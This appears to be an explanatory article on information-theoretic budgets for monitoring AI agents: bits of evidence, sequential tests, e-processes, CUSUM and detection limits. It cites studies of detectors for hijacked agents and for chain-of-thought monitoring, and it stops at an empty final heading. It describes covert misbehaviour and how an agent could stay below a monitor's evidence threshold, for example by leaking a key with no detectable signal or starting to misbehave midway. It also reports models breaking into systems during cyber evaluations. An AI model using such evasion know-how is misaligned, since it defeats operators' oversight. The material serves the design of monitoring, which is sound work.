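# Information-theoretic budgets for detecting covert misbehaviour by AI agents

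## What does it mean to measure evidence of misbehaviour in bits?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. It reads files, runs code and sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next action. Because an agent can work for hours on its own, its operators often use a monitor: a person, a program or another model that observes the agent and judges whether it is misbehaving. Covert misbehaviour, which is harmful or forbidden conduct that the agent tries to make look normal, is especially hard to detect. The monitor rarely has outright proof and must judge from actions, log entries and written reasoning that are each somewhat more or less likely to come from a misbehaving agent than from a well-behaved one.

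Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, can measure in bits how much likelier an observation makes misbehaviour. We can then ask how much evidence a decision needs, how much each kind of observation supplies, and how little a careful agent could reveal. No single work founded this approach to oversight, which draws on hypothesis testing, sequential analysis (tests that run until there is enough evidence), steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking content) and the study of covert channels (unintended routes by which a program can pass information out). Nearly all the theorems predate AI agents and hold for any source of data, but applying them to a particular agent requires knowing the probabilities that go into them.

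### One agent, one monitor, two hypotheses

Take one agent at work on one long task. Either it is behaving properly or it is covertly misbehaving. Write Q for the baseline distribution, which is how observations are distributed when the agent behaves properly, and P for their distribution when it misbehaves. The likelihood ratio of an observation x is P(x)/Q(x), and its base-2 logarithm is the evidence in bits:

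evidence(x) = log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

An observation that is twice as likely under misbehaviour as under normal behaviour provides one bit of evidence of misbehaviour. One that is four times as likely provides two bits, and one that is half as likely provides minus one bit. An observation that is equally likely either way provides no evidence, even if it looks odd.

Suppose the monitor checks each action and either raises an alarm or stays silent. It catches 60% of bad actions, so its miss rate is 40%, and it flags 1% of proper actions, which is its false-alarm rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a misbehaving agent takes a bad action at every check and that the verdicts on different actions are independent.

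| Verdict | Probability under misbehaviour | Probability under proper behaviour | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | +5.9 bits |
| Silence | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | −1.3 bits |

Bayes' rule connects these figures to a verdict on the agent. It multiplies the prior odds of misbehaviour by the likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds, and in logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

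log₂ (posterior odds) = log₂ (prior odds) + bits of evidence

Suppose that one agent in 10,000 misbehaves in this way. The prior odds are 9,999 to 1 against misbehaviour, or −13.3 bits, so the monitor needs 13.3 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Reaching 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1 in favour, which takes another 6.6 bits, for a total of 19.9. A single alarm provides 5.9 bits, which leaves the odds at about 167 to 1 against, a probability of 0.6%. Three independent alarms in a row provide 17.7 bits and raise the probability to about 96%.

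The first alarm raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.6%, which looks small but covers more than a third of the distance to 50% on the log-odds scale. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the rule, recommends log-odds because they preserve the large differences near the ends of the probability range, where a monitor for rare misbehaviour operates.

### Turing's unit

*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce wrote of "weight of evidence" in 1878. The practice of adding up the logarithms of likelihood ratios in a named unit began with British codebreakers. I. J. Good, Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing called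 the unit a ban when the logarithm had base 10. The name came from Banbury, the town where the staff's scoring sheets were printed. A deciban was a tenth of a ban, and a bit is 3.01 decibans.

Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* works through a case in which a man has died and the prior odds that the cause was heart failure are 1 to 4. He died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using invented statistics, Turing gives these facts factors of 8/3, 12/5 and 10, for a total of 18.1 decibans. The factors multiply to 64, which is six bits of evidence. The prior odds are equivalent to minus two bits, so the total is four bits, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. The addition is valid because Turing assumes the three facts are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not.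 A monitor that adds up the evidence from its alarms likewise assumes that the alarms are independent both when the agent is misbehaving and when it is not.

Turing acknowledged a second weakness. Elsewhere in the paper, he calls an argument of this type, which compares a fixed rule in a cipher with pure chance, "to some extent fallacious" because other explanations exist and nobody has listed them all. Similarly, an AI agent that departs from its baseline may have made an honest mistake or followed instructions that an outsider planted in a web page. The departure is evidence of covert misbehaviour only to the extent that covert misbehaviour predicts it better than these other explanations do.

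Surprise is a poor substitute for evidence. Statisticians sometimes convert a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no real effect, into an S-value by taking −log₂ p. Patra and Jha (2026) note in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that users of S-values describe them as "bits of surprise". An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate carries 6.6 bits of surprise however good the monitor is at catching bad actions, but the evidence it provides also depends on the catch rate. If the monitor caught only 1% of bad actions, its alarms would be just as surprising but would provide no evidence, because bad actions would trigger them no more often than harmless ones.

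### Where the prior comes from

The 13.3 bits in the example come entirely from the prior, so it matters whether 1 in 10,000 is a sensible figure. One real count comes from July 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the open internet and broken into somebody's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three such incidents, which by a later count involved six runs. That is about 1 run in 23,500, or 14.5 bits below even odds.

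The search had missed a fourth incident because it was in a set of transcripts outside the search's scope. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and in September reported the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else as severe. In this much wider population, the rate of such runs is about 1 in 69 million, or 26 bits below even odds. A first-stage filter for signs of internet access passed on 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. If it passed on all seven bad runs, a flag from that filter provided about 5.7 bits of evidence, close to what an alarm provides in the example. The second stage would then have to provide about 20 more bits to reach even odds.

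The two counts differ by more than 11 bits because the population changed, with no change in any agent's conduct. Good's *Weight of Evidence* describes the same problem in criminal trials, where the initial probability of guilt is far smaller for a random person in the world than for someone who lives in the village where the crime took place. For a monitor, knowing the setting (a hacking exercise, a misconfigured network) can therefore be as informative as two alarms. Both counts are lower bounds, since they include only what the searches found. They also don't measure covert misbehaviour, because Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on, but had never tried to conceal evidence of their actions.

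When misbehaviour is rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the miss rate. In the example, perfect detection would raise the evidence from an alarm from 5.9 bits to 6.6, while cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to 9.2. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about computer networks long before AI agents were deployed, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

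Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors on records of agents that had obeyed planted instructions. One detector, a simple statistical model, caught 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones, so an alarm supplied 2.0 bits of evidence that a session was hijacked. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, the prior log-odds are −5.6 bits, and the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts are true. Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain such a high proportion of attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision, the share of flags that are correct, of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set where 144 of 165 runs had failed. On that set, the prior odds of failure are already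 2.8 bits above even. The paper acknowledges that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

The number of bits an alarm supplies also depends on which benign behaviour it is compared against. Abbasi and colleagues' statistical detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of a harder benign set. Its alarm therefore supplied 2.7 bits measured against the first set and 1.0 against the second. A second monitor, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to audit each action, supplied about 4.5 bits per alarm on one benchmark and about 1.5 on another. The agents in these tests had been hijacked by attackers who did not adapt to the detector, so an agent trying to hide its misbehaviour could well produce less evidence.

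### Averages and limits

A single verdict is worth +5.9 bits or −1.3. For planning, one wants the average, and that is relative entropy, also called KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible observations. In the example it is 0.6 × 5.9 − 0.4 × 1.3, or 3.0 bits per bad action. Relative entropy is the average amount of evidence that each bad action provides against the agent. Dividing the required bits by this average gives a first estimate of how many actions a monitor must see, and sequential tests turn that estimate into a stopping rule. Turing used the same formula during the war to judge in advance whether a codebreaking procedure would be worth the effort.

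The order of P and Q matters. When the agent behaves properly, the average evidence in its favour is D(Q‖P), which is only 1.2 bits per action here, so this monitor accumulates evidence for an honest agent more slowly than against a dishonest one.

The evidence actually collected can differ widely from the average. In the example, four in ten bad actions produce evidence that the agent is behaving properly. Good reports Turing's result for the case where the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve. If the average is 16 decibans (5.3 bits), there is a one in six chance that the total falls below 4 decibans (1.3 bits) and a one in six chance that it exceeds 28 (9.3 bits). Turing also found that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. For a properly behaving agent in the example, the average is 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 0.404 ≈ 1. An honest agent can get a large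 ratio by chance, but not on average, and the false-alarm guarantees of sequential tests depend on this.

Some questions concern every possible monitor rather than a particular one. For these the useful quantity is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

No monitor, however clever, can have a detection rate that exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than TV. In the example TV is 0.59, exactly the gap between 60% and 1%, so nobody could squeeze a wider gap out of a single verdict. Pinsker's inequality links this distance to relative entropy, measured here in bits:

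TV(P, Q) ≤ √[ (ln 2 / 2) × D(P‖Q) ]

The inequality is most useful when evidence is scarce. If an agent's action gives away 0.01 bits on average, TV is at most 0.059, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch that action at most 6.9% of the time. When evidence is plentiful, the inequality is uninformative. The example's 3.0 bits give an upper bound of 1.02 on TV, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. The 1.2 bits measured in the reverse direction give a more useful bound of 0.65.

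The data-processing inequality covers what happens when somebody summarises, filters or scores the observations before judging them. For any such processing f,

D(f(P)‖f(Q)) ≤ D(P‖Q)

where f(P) and f(Q) are the distributions of the processed result. Processing can make evidence easier to use, but it cannot create any. A monitor that grades each action from 0 to 100 and then reports only "alarm" or "silence" has usually thrown some bits away. The example's 3.0 bits are thus a lower limit on what the actions themselves contain, and a better monitor might extract more.

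Mutual information averages over both hypotheses at once. It is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With M for whether the agent is misbehaving and X for the verdict,

I(M; X) = Σ p(m, x) log₂ [ p(m, x) / (p(m) p(x)) ]

Mutual information depends on the prior, so it is easily misread as a measure of how good a monitor is. If half of all agents misbehaved, one verdict from the example's monitor would supply 0.36 bits of information about M. If one in 10,000 did, a verdict from the same monitor would supply 0.0003 bits. The total uncertainty about M would then be only 0.0015 bits, because "this agent is behaving properly" would nearly always be right, and the verdict would remove about a fifth of that uncertainty.

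Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved a Pinsker-type bound for AI models. They considered a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer or action. This monitor's accuracy can exceed that of the best possible prompt-only monitor by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the misbehaviour, given the prompt. If I is 0.02, the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points. The result is sound, but accuracy is an awkward measure for rare events. If misbehaviour occurs in one case in 10,000, a monitor that always answers "proper" is right 99.99% of the time, so reading the reasoning could improve accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

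### When observations overlap

Adding bits was legitimate in the example because the verdicts were independent under each hypothesis. The chain rule gives the correct sum when they are not. Write D(X) for the relative entropy between the two hypotheses on observation X, and D(Y | X) for the average further evidence from Y once the monitor has seen X. Then

D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y | X)

and mutual information splits in the same way: I(M; X, Y) = I(M; X) + I(M; Y | X). The second observation counts only for what is new in it. Running an identical deterministic monitor twice on the same action adds zero bits.

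Partial overlap between monitors can greatly reduce the evidence a second one adds. Suppose the example includes a second monitor with the same 60% and 1% alarm rates, which repeats the first monitor's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. Once the first has raised an alarm, the second does so with probability 0.80 under misbehaviour and 0.505 under proper behaviour, a ratio of 1.6, so its alarm adds only 0.7 bits. The two alarms together provide 6.6 bits, compared with 11.8 if the monitors were fully independent. Averaged over all verdicts on a bad action, the two monitors provide 3.7 bits instead of 6.0. Two monitors built on the same underlying model, with the same blind spots, may well overlap in a similar way.

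Repeated checks usually overlap, so adding up their bits overstates the evidence, but it can also understate it. Suppose that each of two actions occurs in 10% of tasks, whether the agent is honest or not. Neither action alone is evidence of misbehaviour. But if honest agents do both only by coincidence, in 1% of tasks, while misbehaving agents always do both or neither, and so do both in 10%, then seeing both provides 3.3 bits of evidence that a monitor scoring actions one at a time would miss.

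Anwar and colleagues use the chain rule to split the information a model's reasoning gives about its output into information about the misbehaviour and information about the rest of the output. All of it can be of the second kind, so a chain of thought may predict the agent's code line by line and still give no evidence on whether that code is a cheat.

### Two budgets in the same unit

Bits also measure how much secret information an agent leaks, which is easy to confuse with the amount of evidence that it misbehaved. Good distinguishes information from evidence by remarking that one might want information about Queen Anne, but evidence about whether she is dead.

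An evidence budget concerns whether the agent misbehaves. For the monitor, it is the number of bits to gather before acting, which in the example is 19.9 if the monitor's owner requires 99% certainty. For the agent, it is the number of bits it can reveal before the monitor catches it. A leakage budget concerns the content of a secret S, such as a password or an encryption key, and caps the mutual information I(S; X) between the secret and X, whatever leaves through a channel. Channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, limits how fast an agent could use up a leakage budget.

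Either the evidence or the leak can be large while the other is zero. An agent that deletes a log it was ordered to keep may give the monitor 15 bits of evidence and leak nothing. An agent that sends out a 256-bit key in messages with exactly the same distribution as its normal ones leaks 256 bits and supplies no evidence. The two scales also have different ranges. Whether an agent misbehaves is a yes-or-no question, so observations can carry at most one bit of mutual information about it, while the evidence for "yes" can grow without limit. A 20-bit leak therefore does not count as 20 bits towards the 19.9 bits of evidence the monitor needs.

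## How many observations does a monitor need before it can decide?

As a first estimate, a monitor that needs 10 bits of evidence and gets 0.01 bits from each action must see about 1,000 actions. The true number also depends on when the monitor may stop, how many agents it watches and whether the misbehaviour was there from the start.

### Deciding after a fixed number of actions

The simplest monitor reviews a set number of actions and then decides. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the lowest miss rate computes the likelihood ratio of everything observed and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the same rule is optimal under Bayesian and worst-case criteria. For the example monitor, which flags 60% of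 bad actions and 1% of proper ones, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of flagged actions, so the best rule is to count them and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold.

Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, gives the rate at which errors shrink as the monitor reviews more actions. Hold the miss rate at any fixed level between 0 and 100%. With n independent actions, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate α then falls roughly as 2 to the power −n × D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) is the average evidence per bad action. Solving for n gives the number of actions needed:

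n ≈ log₂(1/α) / D(P‖Q)

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires 10.0 bits of evidence. The example monitor gains 3.0 bits per bad action, so the formula gives 3.3 actions. This is too few, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very long samples and ignores the variation between agents. After 3.3 actions the average misbehaving agent has reached the threshold, but many have not. To keep the miss rate below 5% as well, the monitor has to review eight actions and flag the agent if three or more trigger alarms.

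The same problem arises with weak signals. Suppose each action supplies 0.01 bits, and the formula gives about 1,000 actions. If the total evidence follows a bell curve, as sums of many small pieces tend to, the best test on that many actions still misses 26% of misbehaving agents. Cutting the miss rate to 5% takes about 1,620 actions.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

A fixed sample is wasteful. If the first three actions all trigger alarms, the monitor has what it needs and gains nothing from the other five. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, set out by Wald (1945) in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, removes the waste by letting the evidence determine when to stop. It works as follows:

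1. Start the running total of evidence at zero.
2. After each action, add that action's evidence in bits, which may be negative.
3. If the total reaches an upper threshold A, raise an alarm. If it falls to a lower threshold B, clear the agent. Otherwise, watch another action.

With α for the false-alarm rate and β for the miss rate, Wald's thresholds are

A = log₂[(1 − β) / α]  and  B = log₂[β / (1 − α)]

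For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, A is 9.9 bits and B is −4.3 bits. These thresholds are approximate because the total usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it, but the true false-alarm rate cannot exceed α/(1 − β), which is 0.105% here.

The thresholds also determine how many actions the monitor needs on average. A misbehaving agent's total ends near 9.9 bits 95% of the time and near −4.3 bits the other 5%, for an average of 9.2 bits. At 0.01 bits per action, that takes about 920 actions. An honest agent's total ends near −4.3 bits almost every time. When the signal is this weak, the average evidence per action is nearly the same size for both kinds of agent, so clearing an honest one takes about 430 actions.

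| Actions needed (0.1% false alarms, 5% misses) | Example monitor, agent misbehaving | Example monitor, agent behaving properly | 0.01-bit signal, agent misbehaving | 0.01-bit signal, agent behaving properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 8 | 8 | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| Wald's test (average) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 920 | 430 |

No other test can beat these averages by much. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that Wald's test has the lowest average length under both hypotheses among all tests with the same error rates. Their proof assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed, but each of an agent's actions depends on what came before. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tze Leung Lai extended the result to dependent observations in 1981. Wald's test remains close to optimal for them when the permitted error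 rates are small, provided that the average evidence per action settles quickly enough to a fixed value. A further extension covers cases where the total evidence grows at a changing rate. If it grows only as the square root of the number of actions, doubling the bits required quadruples the number of actions needed.

The optimality results cover only two hypotheses, and an agent may fit neither. Suppose the test assumes that a misbehaving agent does something bad at every step, but this agent does so at only half of them. With a signal of 0.01 bits, the evidence for and against it nearly cancels out. The test takes about 1,480 actions on average and clears the agent about 70% of the time.

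### Why repeated checks flag honest agents

Unlike ordinary statistical tests, Wald's test allows for constant checking. An ordinary test fixes its false-alarm rate for a single look at the data, and every further look adds another chance of a false alarm. The example monitor flags 1% of proper actions, so an honest agent has a 63% chance of at least one alarm in 100 actions and a 99% chance in 500.

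Testing all the data so far, instead of each action separately, slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Suppose that after every action the monitor recomputes a z-score, the number of standard errors between the running average and its expected value. For an honest agent the z-score fluctuates at random, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will eventually cross any fixed cutoff. A monitor that flags an agent at the first "significant" result will therefore flag every honest agent if it runs for long enough.

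Many companies use one language model as a judge to score another's output, and check for changes in the judge by rerunning a z-test on recent data whenever a new score arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that this procedure, at a nominal 5% level, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. When the judge did change, 16 of the procedure's 60 alarms came before the change.

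Replacing the statistics with a language model's judgement does not solve the problem. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested the model GLM-5.2 by giving it summaries of how a computing service had been running and asking it after each day whether the service had changed. The model reported a change too early in 57% of the deployments in one group of 46, and in 71%, 100% and 100% of those in three other groups.

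### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the monitor checks it. Formally, it is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the agent is behaving properly. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what the monitor has seen so far, including "stop as soon as the evidence looks bad".

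The running likelihood ratio is the standard example. For the example monitor, E starts at 1, each alarm multiplies it by 60 and each silence multiplies it by 0.40. If the agent is honest, the average multiplier is exactly 1, which is Turing's result about likelihood ratios for a false hypothesis. E therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets at fair odds that the agent is misbehaving. If the agent is honest, the gambler may get lucky but can't expect to profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

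The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 how rare such luck has to be. For an honest agent,

Probability that E ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the monitor stops the first time E reaches 1/α, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. The expected value of E at that point is at least p/α. Since that expected value can't exceed 1, p is at most α. In bits, the threshold is log₂(1/α), or 10.0 bits for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Wald's upper threshold was 9.9 bits, so the two tests need almost the same amount of evidence to raise an alarm.

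Ville's bound is usually fairly close to the true probability, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), but it is conservative when monitoring ends after a limited time or when E moves in large jumps. For instance, two alarms in a row take the example monitor's E to 3,600, well past the required 1,000.

*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) explains that Wald's test ends by accepting one of the two hypotheses, whereas a test built on an e-process may never stop if the agent is honest. Continuing to test is often better for oversight, because Wald's test would typically clear an agent after four quiet actions and leave its later actions unmonitored.

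An e-process also works well when the monitor doesn't know exactly what misbehaviour looks like. The monitor can compute a likelihood ratio for each of K candidate kinds of misbehaviour and average them. The average is still an e-process, and it falls short of the best candidate by at most log₂ K bits, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 kinds. A wrong guess about misbehaviour slows detection but doesn't cause false alarms. A wrong baseline distribution is more serious, because the false-alarm guarantee holds only for agents that follow the baseline. Errors in estimated likelihood ratios can also invalidate the guarantee.

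Researchers have used these tools in several kinds of AI monitoring, including detecting attempts to steal a model's weights. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes so that auditors can choose each question based on earlier answers, and stop at any time, without raising the false-alarm rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a shortage of reliable labels by having a model label most of the data and using a small set of true labels to correct the model's bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds at every check no matter how poor the model's labels are, but worse labels can delay detection.

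### The cost of watching many sessions

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session sounds strict, but a million honest sessions would produce 1,000 false alarms. An operator who can tolerate only one needs a rate of one in a million, which takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. (The match with the 19.9 bits in the earlier example is a coincidence.)

A monitor needs one more bit of evidence each time the number of sessions doubles, and the number of actions it must observe grows in proportion to the bits. With the 0.01-bit signal and a 5% miss rate, Wald's test takes about 1,865 actions to catch a misbehaving agent at the stricter setting, compared with 920 at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If 100 of the million sessions involve misbehaviour and all run for long enough, either setting catches about 95 of them. The stricter setting reduces the number of false alarms from 1,000 to one.

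Splitting a single stream of data similarly increases the number of bits of evidence needed. Li's main monitor kept a separate e-process for every combination of topic and scoring criterion and raised its threshold in proportion to the number of combinations. The extra evidence was worth requiring, because the split monitor detected a slight fall in quality on a single topic at all three sampling rates tried, while a monitor that pooled all the topics missed it every time. The split monitor's measured false-alarm rate was zero in all 16 configurations.

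An operator could instead limit the proportion of alarms that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which concerns automated searches for a model's failures, draws on a procedure called e-BH that does this. To keep the expected share of false alarms below 10% among a million sessions, e-BH requires 23.3 bits of evidence if it flags only one session. If it flags 100 together, each needs 16.6 bits. The evidence required per session therefore falls as misbehaviour becomes more common.

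### When an agent starts misbehaving midway

So far we have assumed that the agent is either honest or dishonest throughout. An agent might instead work properly for hours and misbehave only when an opportunity appears, which a simple e-process is slow to detect. In the example, each proper action lowers the total by an average of 1.2 bits, so after 500 of them the total is around −618. If the agent then began to misbehave, it would take about 208 bad actions for the total to reach the 10-bit threshold.

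In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple remedy, which is never to let the total fall below zero. Page's procedure, known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), updates a score S after each observation:

new S = max(0, old S + evidence in bits)

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. Only the evidence since S was last at zero counts, so earlier good behaviour no longer helps the agent. With a 10-bit threshold, the example monitor detects the change after an average of 3.6 bad actions when S starts at zero, instead of 208.

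CUSUM offers a weaker guarantee against false alarms. Because it repeatedly resets its score, chance fluctuations will eventually make it flag every honest agent. Statisticians therefore describe its false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before one occurs. A 10-bit threshold guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 actions, so a job of 10,000 actions might produce several false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during that job to about 1% requires an average run length of about a million, or a 20-bit threshold.

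How quickly could any detector react? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, formulated the problem and gave rules that are optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. If the average run length is at least γ, then in that limit

detection delay ≥ log₂ γ / D(P‖Q)

This bound again divides the bits required by the bits per observation. For the example monitor and a γ of 1,000, it is 3.3 actions, close to the 3.6 that CUSUM takes. Lorden also showed that CUSUM approaches the bound as γ grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for this kind of problem. Later researchers proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every false-alarm rate.

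Lorden's definition of delay suits covert misbehaviour because it takes the worst case over both when the misbehaviour starts and what the monitor observed before then. The CUSUM result therefore holds even if the agent chooses when to start misbehaving. It doesn't hold if observations of the misbehaviour don't follow P, the distribution the monitor expects.

The system in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) already applies CUSUM to several streams of data about an AI agent's activity. When an alarm goes off mid-task, the system returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint before the agent can deliver its answer.

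An alarm of this kind shows that something changed, but the change may be in the monitor itself. If the monitor is a language model used as a judge, its supplier can update it without notice. Li had the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The examples never change, so any shift in their scores has to come from the judge. In all 60 runs where the judge was silently replaced by a different version, the method attributed the change to the judge. A method related to CUSUM, calibrated to the same false-alarm budget, detected the change in only 8% of runs.

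### E-valuator: sequential testing of agents

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to agents as they work. It starts with a verifier, a model that scores each step an agent takes. The method then uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If this likelihood ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and Ville's inequality would give the threshold.

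Because the ratio is only an estimate, the researchers set the threshold using a calibration set of runs known to be successful. They record the highest value the ratio reached in each run and choose a threshold that, with high probability, no more than the permitted share of future successful runs will cross. When they instead applied a version of Ville's threshold to the estimated ratios, false alarms exceeded the target on four of the six datasets.

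The experiments covered three agents and six datasets, three for mathematics and three for question answering. Two agents used tools, and the third (Claude Sonnet 4) reasoned step by step. E-valuator kept false alarms within the target on all six datasets and caught more failures than any other method that did so. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, it flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Thresholding the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of failed runs but also 60% of successful ones.

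Stopping failing runs early also saved computation. On the MATH dataset, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The three methods that used only the verifier's scores each needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

These error rates are far too high for a monitor of rare misbehaviour. An alarm that catches 78% of failures but also flags 31% of successes supplies only 1.3 bits of evidence that a run has failed. Stricter targets need much larger calibration sets, because the method can't set a threshold for events too rare to show up in its examples. With the paper's settings, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires about 10,200 successful runs just to set the threshold, and a rate of one in a million requires about 18 million.

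E-valuator also detects failed tasks, which are different from deception. Its null hypothesis is that the final answer will be correct, and an agent can give a correct answer while secretly doing something forbidden. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest applying the method to harmful runs but did not test this.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests E-valuator on harmful text, alongside a much simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever the verifier's score drops below a single calibrated threshold. E-valuator caught more harmful conversations on a set of deliberate attacks by human testers, and the simple rule caught more on a second dataset. On mathematics problems, the two were about equally good at catching errors. The simple rule raised its alarms earlier in all these tests, although this comparison counts only the cases that each method caught. E-valuator's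 theoretical advantage depends on a likelihood ratio that it has to estimate at every step, and estimation errors may cancel much of that advantage.

The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of test. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, Schirmer and colleagues caught over 90% of errors with a dedicated verifier and around 50% with the model's own confidence in its words.

### How close real detectors come to the limit

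*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared working detectors with Lorden's bound. The detectors used 33 measurements per token to detect when a language model starts to hallucinate, or produce false or unsupported content. Human annotators had marked where this happened in the model's outputs.

Itkin estimated that a hallucinated token provides an average of 3.5 nats (5.0 bits) of evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the detector needs log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Lorden's bound is therefore 6.6/5.0, or about 1.3 tokens.

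The best detectors caught less than a third of the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. If each miss counts as the longest possible delay, the average is 56 to 66 tokens. The detectors extract only about 1.1 of the 5.0 bits available per token, which raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens and explains most of the gap between the prediction and the observed 11 to 13. The remaining factor of two comes from applying a long-run formula to detection that happens within a few tokens. Neither recalibrating the scores nor adding another set of measurements with new information helped.

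Even the 1.3-token bound is optimistic. Itkin's calculation treats successive tokens as independent, although their measurements overlap, and a different way of estimating the evidence gives 1.6 tokens. The 1% false-alarm rate also applies to each token, so a clean response of typical length for the collection, about 120 tokens, would trigger about one false alarm on average. Flagging only 1% of clean responses would require a per-token rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, which doubles the bound to 2.6 tokens. Hallucinations aren't deliberately hidden, so a detector of covert misbehaviour would probably have less evidence per token.

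### The case for monitoring deployed models over time

In the discussion article *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie (2026) argues that sequential methods should become standard for language models in use. Xie proposes judging whole sequences of interactions, because a model's answers affect what its users and tools do next. Developers would choose a score for some property, such as how often the model refuses requests, record how the score normally behaves, and run a change detector on it continuously. An alarm could lead to human review, a fallback system or the suspension of a feature. The article reports no experiments, but the false alarms that Li measured support Xie's point that repeated checks need tests designed for them.

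Xie adds that a real change can invalidate a model's earlier statistical guarantees, and developers would then have to rebuild them from new data. Rebuilding is reasonable after a software update but risky when the cause might be covert misbehaviour. If the agent caused the alarm by misbehaving, data collected afterwards would include the misbehaviour, which would then count as normal under the new baseline. A monitor's owner therefore needs to find the cause of an alarm before recalibrating.

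## How much does an agent's written reasoning reveal?

How quickly a monitor reaches a decision depends on how many bits each observation supplies. Many current agents write a chain of thought before they act, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by around forty researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why a model's reasoning can contain things that training discourages in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. Developers train the output to look helpful and harmless, but they usually reward the reasoning only indirectly, for leading to a good final answer.

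### A limit on what reasoning can add

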